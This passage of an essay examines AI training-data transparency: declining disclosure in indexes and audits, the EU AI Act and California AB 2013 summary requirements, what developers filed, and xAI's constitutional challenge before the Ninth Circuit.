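Part of the fall reflects a harder test. Wan and colleagues replaced or changed all but nine of the 100 questions, raised the standard for several of them and assessed some companies for the first time. Other evidence suggests that companies also became less forthcoming. Fourteen submitted reports on themselves in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. Nvidia was among those that declined, although it publishes more about its models than most companies do. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024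 but not in 2025. Among the six companies the index had covered every year, Meta fell from first place in 2023 to last in 2025.

Companies were especially secretive about training data. Eight of the 13 earned no points on five questions about its size, languages, subjects and availability. Wan and colleagues blame copyright lawsuits for part of this, and think companies hide how much computing they use because they see it as a competitive advantage. But they conclude that companies still have a real choice about disclosure, because such pressures cannot explain why IBM answered every question about data, computing and other resources while Mistral answered none.

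Disclosure does seem possible, but it was probably easier for IBM than it would be for OpenAI. Granite 3 is a small model that cost $10 million, and IBM sells it to businesses that may want to know where the data came from before signing a contract. OpenAI has a much larger lead to protect and far more people who might sue. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places in the index, which suggests that customers with enough bargaining power can get developers to disclose.

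Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, looked at individual models instead of companies. They checked the documents for 41 releases from 17 model families, using 24 of the index's questions about pretraining. Because they applied the same questions to every release, changes in the test cannot explain their results. In 24 comparisons between a model and the next one in its family, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

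DeepSeek's first three releases each scored 6 out of 24, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and gave each one's share of the training text. Later reports described the data only in broader categories. Llama's total fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8, because Meta began to explain more about how it processed the data while saying less about where it came from. Source details would be more useful than processing details to a novelist trying to find out whether their book was used.

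| Group | Releases | Average score out of 24 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 27 | 5.19 | 1–10 |
| Fully open | 14 | 16.07 | 14–18 |

Some of this gap exists by definition, because Islam and Zaman put releases in the second group partly for providing data and code, which also earn points on the questions. The more informative finding is that none of the 27 open-weight releases provided training code or described the data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. None of the 14 fully open developers reported how much of the data was in each language as fully as the question required. Researchers could work that out from the data, but a teacher who wanted to know how much Romansh a model was trained on would need help.

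The fully open models have also maintained their scores better. OLMo's score rose from 15 to 17 and stayed there, though OLMo 3 lost points on three questions and gained points on three others. Apertus, which had one release in the audit, scored 15.

Islam and Zaman warn that a lower score does not mean that a company withdrew documents or tried to hide anything. A developer might have kept the same methods without describing them again, and Islam and Zaman gave credit for the old description only if the new report said that it still applied. They also chose the releases themselves, so the results may not hold for all models. Even so, an outsider cannot assume that a report on last year's model describes this year's, which is nearly as bad for oversight as having no report.

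### Safety as a reason for secrecy

Critics sometimes accuse companies of using safety as an excuse to protect their profits. The charge is hard to test directly because worrying about misuse and wanting to sell exclusive access both give a company reason to keep its weights private.

Some evidence suggests that the concern is sincere. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that ethical worries were the main reason Google held back LaMDA, an early conversational model, and that everyone in Turc's management chain was genuinely worried. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclose some things that a company merely avoiding scrutiny would prefer to hide, since admitting that a model could be dangerous can make a company easier to sue. They were among only four of the 13 companies in the transparency index that tested for risks before release and published the results at the time.

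Competition and litigation explain a developer's silence much better than safety does when the information could help a competitor or a lawyer but not a criminal. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI answered at most three of 34 questions about the resources behind their models. Some of those questions ask how much data the company used, which languages it covered or how much water the training consumed. Nobody could build a weapon with the answers, but they might help a rival estimate a company's spending, and a list of data sources might help an author sue.

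Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have all published model weights but kept their training data private. Weights carry most of the danger of misuse, so these companies cannot plausibly say that this danger is their main reason for hiding where their training text came from. If some of the data is hazardous, a developer could leave that part out and publish the rest.

The charge that safety is a pretext for secrecy fits a company that cites safety in general terms and then withholds harmless facts along with dangerous ones. A regulator could expose this by asking the company to explain how someone could misuse each item it withholds. The charge doesn't fit a company that admits its commercial motives, as Anthropic did when it told the public that some information about training was too commercially sensitive to publish.

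## What disclosure laws have obtained so far

Companies that sell access to a model gain little from describing its training data, so some governments now compel them to. The European Union and California both require a *training-data summary*, a public overview of the data a developer trained on. Neither makes developers publish the data itself or their training code, so these laws show what partial disclosure achieves when companies would rather disclose nothing.

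### What the two laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

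The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. In the first part, the developer identifies itself and the model, and gives the types and rough quantity of training data. In the second, it describes its sources, including public datasets, licensed material, web pages, users' data and text generated by other models. In the third, it explains how it handled illegal material and websites whose owners had refused permission for training.

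The template requires much more detail about some sources than others. A developer must name the large public datasets it used, but for licensed material it need only say whether it has licences and what type of content they cover. For web pages, it must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them, though small companies can give a shorter list. A novelist whose stories appear only on a small personal site would probably not find that site on the list. Developers report quantities in wide bands. One band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it could have trained on 10,000 times as much text as another.

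California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, developers must post a "high-level summary of the datasets" on their websites before they offer a generative AI system to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. This requirement covers systems released since 1 January 2022.

The summary must address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces. Four concern the data's origins: who supplied or owned it, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when they collected it, and when they first used it. Six concern its contents: how many data points there are, what types they are, and whether they include copyrighted or otherwise protected material, personal information, aggregate consumer information, or synthetic (computer-generated) data. The other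 two are how the data serves the system's purpose, and whether and why the developer cleaned or altered it.

California's law is broader than the EU's in some respects. It has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises that the law may also cover companies that materially modify someone else's model. A company that retrained a downloaded model and offered it to the public could therefore have to publish its own summary of training data.

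| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians |
| Format | The Commission's template | Any, if it covers the twelve topics |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Probably the state attorney general |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

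### What companies have filed

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the data behind all the company's systems together, so a reader can't tell which data went into the model that ChatGPT uses now. It lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. It gives the size of the datasets as trillions of tokens. According to Popular AI, OpenAI dates the start of its collection to around 2018.

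Inflection AI, a smaller American developer, goes through the topics one by one but is hardly more specific. Its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists the sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". It says the data furthers the company's mission of building models that combine emotional intelligence with raw intelligence, which a company could say about almost any dataset.

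xAI also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers describe this filing as a precaution, a "high-level, limited disclosure" that reveals no trade secrets.

Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues from the style of Anthropic's filing that a chatbot wrote all of it, and that Anthropic and its peers do not seem to take the law seriously. Style is weak evidence, and a document written by a chatbot could still be accurate. But Sokhansanj (2026), a lawyer who compared the filings, reached a similar view of their substance. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* describes both Anthropic's and OpenAI's filings as general, OpenAI's particularly so.

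These early filings could set the standard for other developers. Goodwin believes many of them were waiting to see what the largest companies published and will probably follow their approach. If California accepts a page of generalities from OpenAI, smaller companies will have little reason to disclose more.

The Apertus team published documentation using the EU template with its first models in September 2025, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Xu and colleagues report that the team removed personal information from the data for those models and respected website owners' refusals, even for pages collected before the owners refused. Outsiders can check these claims against Apertus's data and filtering code, whereas for OpenAI the public has only the summary.

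OpenAI's European filings suggest that it responds to deadlines. It published a safety report on GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), which covers an older model, is dated 30 July. The duty to publish had existed for almost a year by then, so the prospect of fines probably mattered more than the duty itself.

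OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated 2 September 2026, states that its figures apply to that model and to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI could therefore release an updated version without publishing a separate summary for it.

### What readers can learn from the summaries

Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of their drawings. A good summary under California's law might name a source and a collection period for the illustrator to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. OpenAI's filing would help even less, since a novelist would learn that the company has used public data gathered since about 2018, which rules out almost nothing. The law also requires developers to say whether their data includes copyrighted material. Almost any large collection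 of web text does, so a truthful "yes" would not show whether a particular book was used.

The EU's list of domains is more promising for copyright holders. If a website known for pirated novels appears on it, a novelist has a specific reason to ask a court for more information. With Apertus, the novelist could search the training data directly.

A privacy regulator can do more with a vague summary because it can demand the missing details. OpenAI's California filing confirms that the company develops its systems partly with information its users provide. It does not show whether this includes conversations about users' illnesses, or how well the company removes names. A regulator with investigative powers can ask about both, and it no longer has to establish that the company uses user information.

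Safety researchers probably gain the least. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) suggests that summaries could help people judge the risk that someone poisoned the data, or that test questions in it have inflated a model's scores. Even a brief summary could also include dates that show where a model's knowledge may be out of date. The other two checks need the data itself, because a statement that a model was trained on trillions of tokens of public data shows only that poisoning and inflated scores are possible.

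The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against people using models to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It says that without transparency about data, the public can't tell whether developers have done this. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether and why they cleaned their data, so a company might mention such a filter, but readers would still have to rely on the company's word that it worked.

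California requires developers to disclose only whether they used synthetic data. The European Commission's template also requires them to name the general-purpose models that generated it, if those models are on the market. Tang and Yen found that recklessness can pass from one model to another, so researchers could use those names to decide what to test for.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win on at least one of its three constitutional claims.

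The first claim concerns trade secrets. American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. xAI says its secrets include the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them. As an example, it says most developers looking for legal data would think of court websites, but one that also used a less obvious source might build a better model. Competitors that learned of the source would immediately copy the idea.

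xAI argues that the law takes its property in two ways. It says that forced disclosure destroys the right to keep others out, which is the whole of what a trade secret's owner has. Failing that, it asks the court to weigh the economic damage, the public purpose of the law, and the company's reasonable expectations when it invested. xAI began building models in spring 2023, and California's legislature did not take up the bill until January 2024.

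Hattingh knows of no case where the first argument has succeeded for a trade secret. The second has succeeded before, but Hattingh doubts that a general summary would reveal much. If xAI had invented a better way to filter data, it could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. xAI's best point is probably that the law covers models it had already released, since it can't change the choices it made about them.

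The company's own filing weakens this claim. If xAI could publish a summary without revealing any trade secrets, complying at that level does it little harm. Its lawyers reply that California might find the summary inadequate and demand more. The trade-secret dispute is therefore mostly about how much detail the law requires, which California has been slow to clarify.

xAI's second claim is that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to say things it would rather not. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass. It also argues that consumers have no use for the information. They care how well a model performs, it says, and would learn more from test results, which xAI already publishes.

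That argument is fair for performance, but people also want to know other things about a model. A parent may want to avoid a company that trained on children's conversations, however good its model is.

The third claim is that the law is too vague to follow. It does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI's lawyers complain that the company cannot know whether its summary "must be 100 words or 100 pages". They add that the twelve topics are only a minimum, so a developer could cover all of them and still fall short.

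Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products, and the government can regulate commercial speech more freely. Someone who wants medical answers, for instance, might reasonably want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

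Bernal therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information, but accepted that later evidence might show the summaries had limited value. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, which was not enough for an injunction.

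Bernal was less receptive to the vagueness claim. He found the list of topics precise and noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. He left some questions for later, including whether the law covers all the data a company considers during development or only the data it trains on.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its opening brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In a later brief, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. California answered that the summaries are factual statements about a product and that xAI had not identified one specific trade secret it would have to publish.

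Several groups filed briefs supporting the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summaries to ingredient labels and argues for a more lenient test than Bernal used. The more lenient test lets the state require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for a relaxed standard.

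The main obstacle for these groups is a 2024 case that the social network X won against California in the same court. X had challenged a law that required social networks to report how they moderate categories of content chosen by the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that the two laws differ because X would have had to reveal its opinions on contested political subjects, whereas AB 2013 covers facts about data. That distinction seems fair for most of the twelve topics, but it is weaker for the one on why a developer altered its data, because a company might have to reveal that it removed material it considered biased.

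The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, and the court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so even a win for California would leave the three claims unresolved.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine SB 53, the Californian law that requires leading developers to publish safety information. But a win for California might not help people who want full publication. The state defends its law partly by saying that a general summary reveals no specific secrets, and it could not say that about a law requiring companies to publish their datasets.

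### Enforcement and effects

AB 2013 contains no enforcement provision. The attorney general would probably have to use California's general law against unfair competition, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to do this. In January 2026, Sokhansanj reported that the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor started any enforcement. *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reports that by March xAI was complaining that the state still had not properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law. At the end of November, Popular AI still described enforcement as a possibility and gave no example. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, which is a short time for an investigation.

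There is also no known case in which a summary under either law led a developer to change a model. The July brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology was meant to show how the public benefits from these disclosures, but its evidence that training data can contain images of child abuse comes from David Thiel's study, which relied on public datasets such as LAION-5B. A company that had trained on those images could have written "publicly available data" in its summary, and readers would not have learned that the images were there.

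Any deterrent effect would be hard to see. In criticizing the law, xAI told the court that developers might remove datasets they feared California would consider biased, but it gave no example. The same pressure could lead a company to drop pirated books, though it is probably weak while companies can satisfy the law by naming broad categories.

These thin results count only partly against publishing data and code, because neither law requires anyone to publish them. The filings show that companies choose the least informative disclosure they think the law allows, and one company went to court over even that. Companies would presumably resist a stronger requirement more. But the filings are not evidence that the data itself would be useless to a novelist or a researcher who could search it.

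### Proposals to require more

In September 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators announced a national disclosure bill. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, would enforce its requirements for certain AI companies. Naming an enforcer would avoid an obvious weakness of California's law. The bill would still be open to xAI's arguments about speech and property, because the Constitution's protections for both also bind the federal government.

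A California bill, AB 412, would give copyright owners more specific information. The version Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 412*, 2025) would let an owner sue a developer that failed to provide a required list of materials or notification. The owner could claim $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater, plus legal costs. If each work counted as a violation, a photographer with 5,000 pictures in the training data could claim $5 million.

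Opponents say the bill requires records that do not exist. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text or takes a picture, and no register covers everything on the web. Developers collect pages by web address and usually don't know who owns each paragraph or photograph. A requirement to list every owner in advance would therefore be nearly impossible to meet for a dataset of billions of pages.

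The objection is much weaker when an owner asks about a particular work. The developer then doesn't need a register, because it can search its data for that work and tell the owner whether it is there, although pictures are harder to match than text.

In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged Californian lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders even whether their works are in the training data, according to *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025). Gray said that AI companies increasingly work with copyright holders, and cited OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press. Such contracts help large news organisations, but few novelists have the bargaining power to get one. A legal right to be told whether their works were used would help novelists more, provided that an inspector or a court could search the training data and catch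 a company that answered falsely.
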